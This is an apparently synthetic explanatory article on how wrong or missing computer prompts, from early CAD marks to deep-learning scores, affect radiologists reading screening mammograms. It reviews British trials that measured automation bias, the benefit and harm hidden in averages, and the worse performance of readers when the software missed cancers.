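# Reader errors caused by incorrect computer prompts in mammography, from computer-aided detection to deep learning

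## How mammograms are read and how software prompts the reader

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. Health services use it to screen women who have no symptoms, looking for cancers while they are still small. Someone has to interpret every image, and software that helps by marking suspicious areas has been on the market since 1998. Newer systems also score the images or suggest a category for them. The software is often right, but it fails to mark some cancers and marks a good deal of healthy tissue. A wrong or missing mark may lead the person reading the image to make an error they would not have made alone. Experiments on this effect go back to the early 2000s.

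### The examination and the decision

A standard examination produces two images of each breast, one from above (craniocaudal, or CC) and one from the side (mediolateral oblique, or MLO). Two angles are used because normal structures that overlap in one view can look like a lump or hide one. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for screening every three years, from their early fifties until they turn 71. The people who interpret the images, here called readers, may be radiologists, specially trained radiographers or breast clinicians.

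Nearly all the mammograms a reader looks at are normal. English services screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), sets a minimum of 4,000 screening cases a year for each reader. At the English rate, those cases would include about 36 cancers found by screening, fewer than one a week.

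For each woman, the reader decides between a return to routine screening and a recall for further tests, which can include a physical examination, more mammograms, an ultrasound scan and a biopsy. According to *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025), four of every 100 women screened need further tests, and one of those four has cancer. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reported a similar proportion of cancers among women recalled nationally in 2023/24, when services referred 68,664 women for further checks and 16,677 of them had cancer.

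### Sensitivity and specificity

Two percentages describe a reader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader does not recall. Suppose 1,000 women are screened and ten have cancer. A reader recalls eight of the ten, along with 30 of the 990 healthy women. The reader's sensitivity is 8/10, or 80%, and their specificity is 960/990, or 97%. Of the 38 women recalled, about one in five has cancer.

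The example also shows why neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone. A reader who recalled nobody would be right about 990 women in 1,000, with perfect specificity and zero sensitivity. Because cancer is so rare, one percentage point of specificity represents about ten women here, while one missed cancer lowers sensitivity by ten points.

Readers settle at different points on this trade-off. Lee and Abraham's *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2023) reported a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 92.2% for American screening with tomosynthesis, a newer technique that shows the breast in thin slices (cited in Medical Xpress, 2023). Readers judged 8.3% of those examinations abnormal, about twice the English recall rate, and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000. The comparison is loose because the two populations differ in age and in how often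 women attend.

A missed cancer usually comes to light later as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram judged normal. Some interval cancers grew after the screening visit, but reviews cited in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that 20–25% were visible on the earlier images to reviewers who knew about the cancer. Knowing about a cancer makes it easier to see, so this figure overstates how many a reader could fairly have caught. Still, the software's designers hoped to reduce these misses.

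The rarity of cancer in screening also makes it hard to study how readers perform. At the English rate, an experiment would need well over 6,000 ordinary cases to include 60 cancers. Most experiments therefore use an enriched test set, which contains far more cancers or software errors than real screening does. Readers usually notice that they are in such a test and may read differently because of it.

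### One reader or two

The NHS programme requires double reading, in which two readers examine every woman's mammograms. Services can choose to have the second reader work blind, without knowing the first reader's opinion, but the accompanying paperwork sometimes reveals it. If the two disagree, the case can go to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to limit the number of recalls.

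According to the NHS guidance, arbitration can raise specificity but not sensitivity. Arbitrators see only cases that at least one reader has flagged, so no one later in the process will catch a cancer that both readers miss. A misleading prompt shown to both readers could cause such a miss.

European guidelines also suggest double reading with arbitration or a consensus meeting, but don't specify whether the two readings should be independent. In the United States, one reader is the norm. Adding a second reader brings a modest gain. In a Dutch programme described in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first radiologist recalled 3.0% of 99,013 women and found 6.2 cancers per 1,000. Adding a blinded second radiologist raised those figures to 3.6% and 7.0. The second reader added 612 recalls, 82 of which led to a cancer diagnosis.

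Readers seem to influence one another even without software. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 Scottish examinations in which the second reader did not initially see the first reader's opinion but could look it up. Second readers agreed more often with a first reader who had more experience than they did, and less often with one who had less. The records did not show who had looked, so the influence is inferred from the pattern of agreement. The researchers did not find that pairs who agreed more detected fewer cancers, but their data could not rule it out.

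### BI-RADS categories

Several experiments ask for something finer than a yes or no to recall. They use BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. Each category carries a recommendation and, in most cases, a range for the likelihood of cancer. The current ones appear in the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025):

| Category | Meaning | What happens next | Likelihood of cancer |
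|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | More imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms | Not given |
| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Biopsy | Above 2%, up to 10% |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Biopsy | Above 10%, up to 50% |
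| 4C | High suspicion | Biopsy | Above 50%, below 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment | Not given |

The 2025 manual kept this overall structure (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026, *BI-RADS v2025*), so the categories in slightly older experiments still mean much the same. In American statistics, a screening result of 0, 3, 4 or 5 counts as abnormal.

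The percentages are less exact than they look, because readers have to judge the probability from a shape, an edge or a scatter of white specks. They describe each feature in words before choosing a category. A mass has a "circumscribed" margin if at least 75% of its edge is sharp, and an "obscured" one if neighbouring tissue hides a quarter or more of an otherwise sharp edge. Specks of calcium are "amorphous" if they are too small or hazy for the reader to name their shape. Two competent readers can disagree about any of these descriptions, and a disagreement between category 3 and category 4A can decide whether a woman waits six months or has a biopsy.

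Measurements of agreement support this. In *Performance of Double Reading Mammography in an Iranian Population*, two radiologists rated the same 642 breasts. They used category 5 ten and eleven times. But one put 17.9% of the breasts in category 2 and 31.2% in category 0, while the other put 10.5% and 39.7% in those categories. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, a study of breast ultrasound, similarly found good agreement on category 5 and varying opinions on categories 3 and 4. The middle categories seem to be difficult in both kinds of image.

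This complicates any experiment on wrong categories, because a suggestion one step from the official answer may fall within the range where good readers differ anyway, unlike a suggestion of category 2 for an obvious cancer.

### Two generations of software

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, came first. In its original form, the system searched a digitised copy of the mammogram for features its designers had specified and placed marks, called prompts, on the areas that matched. The prompts drew attention to places a reader might have overlooked, and the reader then had to decide what they were. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, stress that CAD was not meant to be a diagnostic tool.

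Designers built CAD to mark as many cancers as possible, which meant that it also made many false marks. One leading system, the R2 ImageChecker, had a reported sensitivity of up to 90%, and in one study it made an average of 2.06 marks per case. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,060 marks. About nine of the women would have a cancer for screening to find, so even if the system marked all of those cancers in both views, more than 99% of its marks would be false, and readers would have to dismiss them.

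The newer generation uses deep learning. Developers train a network on large numbers of mammograms, and it learns for itself which patterns go with cancer. These AI systems still mark regions, but they also score a region or the whole examination, and some suggest a BI-RADS category. In the MASAI screening trial in Sweden, Transpara marked suspicious areas and gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations rated 10 went to two readers and all the others to one, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). A score that is too low can therefore do harm before anyone has opened the images, because it removes the second reader.

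A score also gives the reader a different kind of information from a CAD mark. The mark prompts the reader to look again at one spot, whereas a low score or a benign category suggests an answer to the question the reader is supposed to decide.

### When the reader sees the output

CAD was meant to be used after an unaided reading. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2002), approved the Second Look system to mark regions "after the initial reading has been completed", to reduce "observational oversights". The reader was to interpret the mammogram as usual, switch on the prompts, check for anything missed and revise the decision if necessary. The MASAI readers also read first without the marks and then with them.

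Other products show their output from the start. The maker of the FDA-listed *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software* intended radiologists to use it while reading a tomosynthesis examination. It finds up to five suspicious densities and blends them into a summary image of the breast. Readers who use such a tool may never form an unaided opinion, in which case they cannot tell whether the software changed their mind.

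However, a reader who knows that prompts are coming may search less thoroughly during the unaided first look. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reanalysed a British trial with 50 readers and found some evidence that experts used CAD in ways its developers had not intended, and that this did harm.

### How a prompt can be wrong

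When a woman has cancer, CAD can fail in two ways. It may put no marks on the images, which Alberdi and colleagues call an "unmarked" cancer, or it may put marks only in the wrong places, which they call an "incorrectly marked" cancer. Both are false-negative prompts, but images without marks look like an all-clear to the reader, while misplaced marks are a distraction. If any mark falls on the cancer, the output counts as correct, however many false marks appear elsewhere.

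Any mark on a normal case is a false-positive prompt, so a system that averages two marks per case produces false prompts for most healthy women.

Scores and categories can be wrong by degrees. An AI system may mark a cancer in the right place but rate it as probably benign, or give a harmless cyst a category that calls for a biopsy. Whether a middling score on a cancer counts as an error depends on the chosen threshold, so error rates for AI systems also depend on that threshold, unlike a simple count of CAD marks.

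### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own evidence. The term comes from aviation research. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues studied pilots in a simulated flight and divided their mistakes into omissions, where the pilot failed to act because the aid had raised no alarm, and commissions, where the pilot followed wrong advice. Skitka and colleagues then found the same errors among students doing similar monitoring tasks. Many of the students followed a faulty aid even though the experimenters had told them that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

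In mammography, a reader makes an error of omission by failing to recall a woman whose cancer the software did not mark, and an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark. Conti and colleagues give an imagined example of omission in which a radiologist on a busy day sees that the AI system has flagged nothing, signs the report quickly and misses a small mass. Their second example fits these categories less well. The system highlights a lesion but gives it a low score, and the radiologist dismisses a well-founded concern about its edges. The radiologist has accepted an incorrect score, much as a reader who makes an error of commission accepts a false mark, but the result is a missed cancer. Conti and colleagues class this as anchoring, which is holding on to early information despite later evidence against it.

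Readers can also make the opposite error and ignore correct prompts. Researchers on automation call this disuse, and CAD might encourage it because readers must dismiss many false marks for each true one.

In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues define automation bias as people making more errors with an aid than they make on the same task without it. A missed cancer that the software left unmarked is not enough to show this bias. The cancer may have been so faint that the reader would have missed it anyway, and the software may have failed for the same reason. An experiment therefore has to include unaided reading of the same images, either by the same readers on another occasion or by a similar group.

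## The British trial in which prompts made no difference on average

At the start of the 2000s, the NHS's Health Technology Assessment programme funded a large experiment that met this condition. Fifty readers interpreted the same mammograms with and without prompts. Taylor, Champness and colleagues found no significant change in the readers' average sensitivity or specificity (*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening*, 2005). A group at City University London then reanalysed the data over most of a decade and argued that the prompts had helped with some cancers and done harm with others, with both effects hidden in the average.

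### How the trial worked

The researchers hoped that CAD would allow less qualified readers, especially radiographers, to take a radiologist's place as second reader. They recruited 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians and ran the trial at five English screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002. All the readers were experienced in screening, but none had worked with CAD.

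The test set contained 180 cases, 60 of them cancers. Screening had found 40 of the cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers; a panel of radiologists had reviewed the earlier mammograms and judged that these cancers had been missed. One case in three was a cancer, compared with about one in 110 in English screening.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes the procedure. Each reader went through the cases twice, once with prompts and once without, in three sets of 60, with at least a week between the two readings of a set. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions separately for each reader. Both times, the reader had the original films on a viewer and a paper printout of the digitised images. In the prompted condition, the printout also showed the R2 ImageChecker's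 marks. Readers drew any suspicious features on the paper, rated them and chose one of four decisions: recall, discuss but probably recall, discuss but probably not recall, or no recall.

A training session had covered how often prompts appear and where they tend to be wrong. Readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the prompts, and to decide as if they were the only person reading the case, which is not how the NHS programme works. They also did not have the earlier mammograms and medical records available in everyday practice.

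The software did worse on these cases than expected from its reputation. It correctly marked 45 of the 60 cancers (75%), but it also put marks on 99 of the 120 healthy women's mammograms.

### The null result

Taylor and colleagues reported a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 76% to 80%, both with and without prompts. For specificity, the interval was 81% to 86% without prompts and 81% to 87% with them. Prompts did not help radiographers catch up with radiologists, partly because radiographers' sensitivity was not clearly lower without prompts. It was between 71% and 81% unaided, compared with 75% to 81% for radiologists, and between 69% and 79% with prompts.

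The same team then ran a second study, with 35 readers and 120 cases chosen to favour CAD. Each of the 44 cancers had previously been missed by a reader, and the researchers gave preference to those that the software had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%, but neither change was quite significant. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.4, so a useful benefit remained possible. According to an economic analysis of the two studies, prompting would raise costs.

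Taylor and colleagues suggested that prompts made no difference on average because the software made too many false marks and was poor at finding subtle cancers, and because a prompt does not help a reader decide what a feature is. They also thought readers might do better with more practice.

### Did the readers ignore the prompts?

Readers could have produced the null result simply by ignoring the prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) tested this explanation in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* by separating the cases the software got right from those it got wrong.

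The researchers first calculated how much correct prompts could improve the readers' sensitivity. Without prompts, the 50 readers made 2,994 decisions about cancers (six were missing), of which 741 were wrong. CAD had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those 741. If the readers had acted on every correct prompt and still identified all the cancers they had identified without prompts, their sensitivity would have risen by 314/2,994, or 10.5 percentage points. Warren Burhenne and colleagues had done a similar calculation, in work that helped support the FDA's approval of CAD, and found a potential gain of about 16 points.

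The actual gain was far smaller. With prompts, the readers still missed correctly marked cancers 279 times, only 35 fewer than before. The error rates for all four combinations of case and software output were:

| Type of case | Reader's error | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | Not recalled | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancer, unmarked or marked only in the wrong place | Not recalled | 57.1% | 59.4% |
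| Healthy, no marks | Recalled | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| Healthy, at least one mark | Recalled | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The change in every row is in the direction expected if readers were following the software, but only the change for healthy women without marks was statistically significant. Fewer of these women were recalled, which was an improvement and also suggests that readers took a printout without marks as reassurance.

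Observers who filmed readers during the trial and in ordinary screening saw some of them do this. They also saw readers use prompts to settle doubtful decisions. One reader said of a woman with dense breasts, "This is a case where without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

Alberdi and colleagues also examined the decisions that changed between the two readings. When CAD had marked the cancer, 147 decisions were better with prompts and 113 were worse. When CAD had missed it, 73 were better and 89 were worse. The odds of a change for the worse were 1.58 times as high when CAD had missed the cancer (p = 0.027). This test assumes that the decisions are independent, but they all came from the same 50 readers and 60 cancers, so the p-value is probably too small. A comparison using a single value for each cancer was barely significant (p = 0.045).

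Correct prompts cannot explain the 73 improvements on cancers that had no correct prompt. Those readers made a better decision on one occasion than on the other, and chance may also explain other changes in the trial. Over the whole trial, about 17% of decisions switched between recall and no recall. In their 2004 paper, Alberdi and colleagues reported that 28% of decisions changed, apparently counting moves between neighbouring points on the four-point scale. They could not exclude random variation as the cause of the patterns they saw.

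### The readers' marks, feature by feature

A decision to recall does not show what the reader noticed. If a woman has a faint cancer in one place and a harmless shadow in another, a reader who recalls her because of the shadow is counted as having found the cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, therefore went back to the paper forms, on which readers had drawn each feature and rated their suspicion from 1 to 5.

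For each cancer, the team traced the software's prompts and an expert radiologist's marks onto a transparent sheet. They laid the sheet over each reader's form and recorded which marks coincided. This took one person six months, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a news report from the conference where Alberdi presented the work. The resulting database held 2,889 reports on 59 of the 60 cancers. The documents for the other cancer were no longer available.

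Fourteen of the cancers were so obvious that all 50 readers recalled them in both conditions, and the researchers set these aside. In the other 45, the expert identified 82 features of cancer. CAD prompted 48 of these correctly, gave one the wrong type of prompt and left 33 unprompted.

Readers using CAD marked the correctly prompted features 1.6 percentage points more often than when they read the same images unaided, and the other 34 features 4.7 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant. With 95% confidence, the rise was at least 0.7 points and the fall at least 1.9.

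The false prompts had the largest effect. Readers marked harmless areas 12.3 percentage points more often when they could see a prompt there (lower bound 8.4), which would not have happened if they had been ignoring the prompts. But the share of these areas that they rated as suspicious (3 or higher) rose by only 4.9 points, so many readers evidently marked a prompted area and then judged it harmless. All of these areas were in women who had cancer somewhere, because the team had not yet entered the forms for healthy women.

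The loss of 4.7 points was measured in features. A cancer could have several, so a reader who left one unmarked had not necessarily missed the cancer. In the table above, the corresponding change in missed cancers was 2.3 points and not significant. The analysis also relied on one expert to locate the cancers. Still, it has an advantage over much of the group's other work with these data, because the researchers sorted the features by what the software had done, which did not depend on how any reader had performed.

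The forms also showed that about 13.5% of the recalls of these 45 women were for something other than the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without, but only 78 involved the same reader and the same woman both times. Further tests might still find the cancer, although the reader would have directed the next doctor to the wrong place.

Alberdi told the conference that prompts had the unintended effect of making readers more suspicious of the marked areas. A radiologist in the audience who used CAD regularly disagreed, saying, "That is exactly what CAD is for". If many users shared that view, instructions to treat a prompt purely as a reminder to look would have been unlikely to work.

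### Estimating the effect of difficulty and skill

In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues asked whether the effect of CAD depended on the cancer and on the reader. The trial suited this question because, as far as they knew, it was the only one in which every reader had examined every case both with and without CAD.

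They first gave each cancer a difficulty, *d*, equal to the share of readers who missed it without prompts. A cancer missed by 12 of the 50 readers had a *d* of 0.24, which was also the average *d*. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero.

Each reader received a skill score, *s*, calculated from their unaided reading:

*s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalled 78% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women would have a specificity of 80% and a score of 0.78 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.58. Perfect reading gives a score of 1. Someone who recalled women at random would score about 0, however many they recalled, because any gain in sensitivity would be matched by an equal loss of specificity. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 and averaged 0.57.

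The researchers then fitted two logistic regressions, one to the unaided decisions and one to the prompted decisions. Each estimates the probability *p* that a reader of skill *s* will recall a cancer of difficulty *d*. A logistic regression predicts the logarithm of the odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which keeps the estimated probability between 0 and 1. The candidate terms were rescaled versions of difficulty and skill, their squares and cubes, and products of the two. A stepwise procedure kept a term only if it improved the fit by more than a set penalty for added complexity. Both final equations included a product of difficulty and skill, so a skilled reader's advantage could vary with the cancer's difficulty.

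The estimated impact of CAD is the difference between the two fitted probabilities:

impact(*d*, *s*) = *p*(with prompts) − *p*(without prompts)

For the full set of cancers, the impact of prompts on the fitted probability of recall ranged from −0.225 to +0.087. The highest value was for a reader with a skill of 0.51 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.28, where the probability rose from 0.663 without prompts to 0.750 with them. The lowest was for a reader with a skill of 0.758 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.50, where the probability fell from 0.735 to 0.510. Only one reader was that skilled, so this estimate depends heavily on one person.

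Povyakalo and colleagues plotted the impact for every combination and looked for places to divide the groups. A skill of 0.65 seemed to separate the readers CAD had helped from those it had hindered, with 44 readers below 0.65 and six at or above it. They also divided the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, which gave 45 easier cancers and 15 difficult ones. They then checked the original decisions to see whether these groups differed.

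With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled slightly more of the easier cancers, and their sensitivity for these rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most discriminating readers' sensitivity for the difficult cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points with CAD (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), from about 40% to about 26%.

### Cancers that were hard for both

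The software was least useful on the cancers for which readers most needed help:

| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, unaided | 89.8% recalled | 29.3% recalled |
| 6 most discriminating readers, unaided | 92.2% recalled | 40.4% recalled |
| CAD alone | 82.2% correctly marked (37) | 26.7% correctly marked (4) |

These counts add up to 41 cancers correctly marked by CAD, but the same paper gives 45 elsewhere. The difference is too small to change the pattern.

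The City group came to CAD from software reliability, where engineers sometimes run two differently written programs on the same task and compare the answers. This protects against errors only if the programs tend to fail on different inputs, and the same is true of a reader and a CAD system. If their misses had been unrelated, software that marked 75% of the cancers would have marked about 556 of the 741 that unaided readers got wrong, but it marked 314. Even a reader who responded perfectly to every prompt would therefore have benefited much less than a sensitivity of 75% might suggest.

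Alberdi and colleagues concluded from this in 2005 that a manufacturer might help readers more by tuning the software for the kinds of cancer that people tend to miss than by raising its overall sensitivity. They had not tested the idea, and it may not be easy to carry out, because a faint cancer gives the software little information too.

### How far to trust the result for skilled readers

The loss among the six best readers is the most striking result in the reanalysis, but also one of the least reliable. Povyakalo and colleagues chose both cut-offs between groups after seeing the plot, then tested the groups on the same decisions used to make it. Noisy data usually dip somewhere by chance, and grouping the readers who fall in the dip will produce an apparent loss. The confidence interval does not adjust for choosing the groups this way. The researchers call their method exploratory, and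 Taylor and colleagues had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

The numbers are also small. The six readers made 89 unaided decisions about the difficult cancers, and 36 were correct. A fall of 0.145 amounts to about 13 decisions, or roughly two per reader.

Regression to the mean could also make CAD look harmful to the best readers, even if it had no effect on them. The researchers used the unaided readings to identify these readers, then compared those same readings with the prompted ones. A group chosen for having the best results on one occasion will include some readers who were lucky, so its results will tend to be closer to the average on another occasion, with or without prompts.

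Povyakalo and colleagues replied that the skill score was not significantly correlated with unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08). If the six had not been selected for high sensitivity, there was no reason to expect their sensitivity to fall. This is only partly convincing, because a p-value of 0.08 in a sample of 50 readers is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The six also had a clear lead over the other readers on the difficult cancers, 40% to 29%, and lost it with CAD, which is much the same pattern that luck would produce.

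In the feature-level paper, Alberdi and colleagues guarded better against this statistical error. For a similar regression, they calculated skill and difficulty from both conditions together, so that a lucky unaided session could not by itself put a reader in the top group. They still found a significant loss for the most effective 10–20% of readers, on features of moderate difficulty. But the analysis used the same readers and cancers, so it was not an independent replication.

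It also makes the harm harder to explain. CAD had correctly prompted the features in that regression, so if the best readers did worse on them, they cannot simply have been reassured by a missing mark. The 2013 paper does not settle the cause either. When the researchers split the cancers by whether the prompt was correct, they found no significant effect in either group. They found a loss of 0.12 among the six readers on interval cancers, 11 of which had no correct prompt and nine of which did. With so few readers, an analysis that divides the cases again could easily miss a real effect.

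The 2008 paper suggests that prompts may distract skilled readers, or that these readers may see so many false marks that they learn to be less suspicious of a doubtful feature when the software marks it. A possible parallel outside medicine comes from an experiment with spelling and grammar checkers by Galletta and colleagues, which Alberdi and colleagues cite in their handbook chapter. In that experiment, the errors that the software missed harmed the work of skilled users more than that of less skilled users.

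The score used to identify "skilled" readers was only weakly related to sensitivity, so the top readers ranked highly largely because they recalled few healthy women. They may have been reluctant to recall women when in doubt, and a missing or unconvincing prompt could have been enough to lead them not to recall. All 50 readers were experienced, so the result does not show how novices respond to prompts.

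### How benefit and harm can cancel out

The feature-level figures show most simply how real effects can vanish from an average. The 48 correctly prompted features gained 1.63 points and the other 34 lost 4.70. The average change across all 82 is

(48 × 1.63 − 34 × 4.70) / 82 = −1.0 point,

which was not significantly different from zero. The loss per feature was nearly three times the gain, but more features gained than lost.

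The same software and readers would have produced a different average with a different set of mammograms. If the two effects stayed the same size, they would balance in a set where CAD correctly prompted 74% of the features. CAD would appear to help if that percentage were higher and to do harm if it were lower. The City group later assembled a set in which CAD had missed most of the cancers. Readers who saw its output did significantly worse on that set than a similar group who did not.

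The recall decisions in the main trial were less evenly balanced. Readers correctly recalled cancers 2,253 times without prompts and 2,270 times with them, a net gain of 17. The 2013 percentages imply that, with prompts, the 44 readers made about 32 more correct decisions on the easier cancers and the six made about 13 fewer on the difficult ones. The changes for the remaining combinations of readers and cancers almost cancelled out. So even if the loss among the best readers was real, readers as a whole correctly recalled cancers very slightly more often with prompts.

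However, women with cancers that were easier to detect were slightly more likely to be recalled when their reader used CAD, while women with difficult cancers may have been less likely to be recalled. This was particularly so if their reader was one of those most likely to find such cancers without CAD.

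## The British experiment with cancers the computer had missed

CAD seemed most likely to do harm on cancers it had failed to mark, but the trial included only 15 or 16 of these (papers differ on the number). In most of these cases the software had marked something else on the films, and only one or two cancer cases in each of the trial's three sets had no marks at all. The City group therefore ran a further experiment, which Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) described in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. In the new set, CAD had missed two-thirds of the cancers. Readers who saw its output recalled 52% of the cancers, while a similar group who read the same films without it recalled 68%.

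### Building the set

The group wanted a number for a mathematical model of readers and software working together: the probability that a reader gets a cancer wrong when CAD has also got it wrong. The makers of the R2 ImageChecker supplied 60 cases from the collection they had used to train it. A biopsy or a clear result at a later screening round had established each diagnosis, and the same version of the software had processed the images as in the trial. Half the women had cancer, which appeared mainly as a mass in 20 of them and as calcium specks in ten. The software's output was:

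| | Cancer correctly marked | Marks only in the wrong place | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 women with cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 30 healthy women | – | 12 | 18 |

The researchers planned to use readers from the trial, who knew CAD as a sensitive tool and might use it differently if they noticed how often it was now failing. They therefore made the new set look like another part of the trial. It had 60 cases, like each of the earlier sets, which had contained between 15 and 25 cancers. The researchers included 30, hoping that nobody would notice the increase. They included ten cancers that CAD had marked correctly, one fewer than the lowest number in any trial set, so that readers would still see useful prompts about as often as before.

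They had less success with the healthy women. The paper gives CAD's specificity on the new set as 27%, within the range of the trial sets, but its table shows that 18 of the 30 healthy women (60%) had no marks. Each trial set had contained six to 11 healthy women without marks. In the new set, 27 of the 60 cases had no marks, so readers saw an unmarked printout far more often than they had in the trial.

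### Two groups of readers

Twenty readers from three screening centres (twelve radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician) went through the set once, with prompts. They received the same instructions as in the trial, and nobody told them that CAD would perform worse. Their sensitivity averaged 52% and ranged from 27% to 70%. In the trial, readers with prompts had averaged 76%.

The researchers had not expected such a low figure and could not explain it from these readings alone. The prompts might have misled the readers, or the set might have contained cancers that nobody could see. To find out, the researchers needed unaided readings of the same films, which they had not planned to collect.

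The researchers recruited 19 other readers, also from three British centres: six radiologists, seven radiographers and six breast clinicians. Eleven had taken part in the trial. The first 20 readers had limited time and might have remembered the cases, so the researchers did not ask them to read the set again. The new group examined the films on the same kind of viewer, but recorded their findings on a plain diagram of the breasts because they had no printout of the images.

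The shares of correct decisions in the two groups were:

| Type of case | With CAD (20 readers) | Without CAD (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, at least one mark | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The unaided group did better on every type of cancer and worse on both types of healthy case. The differences were statistically significant for the two types of cancer that CAD had missed, for healthy women without marks, and for overall sensitivity.

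The two groups of readers differed most on the nine cancers that CAD had not marked. An average reader recalled about two of them with CAD and about four without it. All 20 readers who used CAD missed the same two of these cancers. Of the 19 who read without it, six recalled one of the two and four recalled the other.

### Were the cancers visible?

Even the unaided readers' sensitivity of 68% was low. Alberdi and colleagues showed the 30 cancers again to six of these readers, whom the heads of their centres considered among the most senior or experienced. The six now knew where each cancer was. They rated how hard it was to detect and interpret, and estimated how many readers would recall it. Their estimates correlated closely with the unaided group's actual decisions (0.84).

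For seven of the cancers, at least half the judges thought that almost no one would recall the woman. The researchers kept one of the seven because at least two judges called it "visible but difficult". They removed the other six as probably occult, meaning not visible on a mammogram. Some judges could not see five of these six even with a magnifying glass. CAD had put no marks on four of the six cases and had marked only the wrong places on the other two.

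When these six cancers were excluded, average sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For the five remaining unmarked cancers, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without. For the nine that CAD had marked only in the wrong place, it was 55% with CAD and 67% without. All three differences were still significant, so invisible cancers could not fully explain the gap.

Judging from the percentages before and after the six cases were excluded, the unaided readers had recalled these women about 45% of the time and the readers with CAD only about 19%. If the cancers were truly invisible, the unaided readers recalled these women for some other reason. Most of the six had dense breasts and films of poor technical quality, which may have made readers uneasy. Alternatively, the judges may have been wrong to call the cancers invisible. If they were right, part of the original gap arose because the unaided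 readers were more willing to recall a woman without having seen her cancer.

### What the readers noticed

Only ten of the 20 readers with CAD returned the final questionnaire, which asked them to compare the new set with the sets in the trial. Eight thought the new set contained the same proportion of cancers or a lower one, and eight thought its cases were as easy to read or easier. Four believed CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although the share had risen from roughly 30% to 67%.

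Five readers said the prompts had been more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones. They were partly right, since CAD had marked only 12 of the 30 healthy women, compared with 29 or more in each of the trial sets. But they apparently did not realise that the software was also leaving many more cancers unmarked, and Alberdi and colleagues present their comments as a sign that readers had overlooked the software's failures. Readers do not learn the diagnoses during a session, so they cannot tell an unmarked cancer that they have missed from a healthy woman whom the software has rightly left unmarked.

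### A shortened search or a changed interpretation

A missing prompt could cause a missed cancer in two ways. A reader who sees no marks might look less carefully or stop searching early, and never notice the cancer. Researchers had usually explained errors of omission in aviation experiments as this kind of loss of vigilance. Alternatively, the reader might see the suspicious area, be unsure what it is, and decide it is harmless because CAD has not marked it.

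Readers also make both kinds of error without software. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites earlier research in which radiologists missed some cancers because they failed to find them, and others because they noticed the abnormality but dismissed it. A reader who takes a missing mark as a sign that a doubtful feature is harmless is using CAD for diagnosis, not just as a reminder to look.

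In the 2004 paper, the City group thought that both explanations were plausible and might apply together. A year later, Alberdi and colleagues leaned towards the second. Readers in the trial had taken reassurance from missing prompts. They had also formed expectations about which features CAD would mark, and often said they had expected a particular prompt. A reader with such expectations could easily attach meaning to a missing prompt. The group had found no evidence, in either the trial or the new experiment, that readers had cut their searches short.

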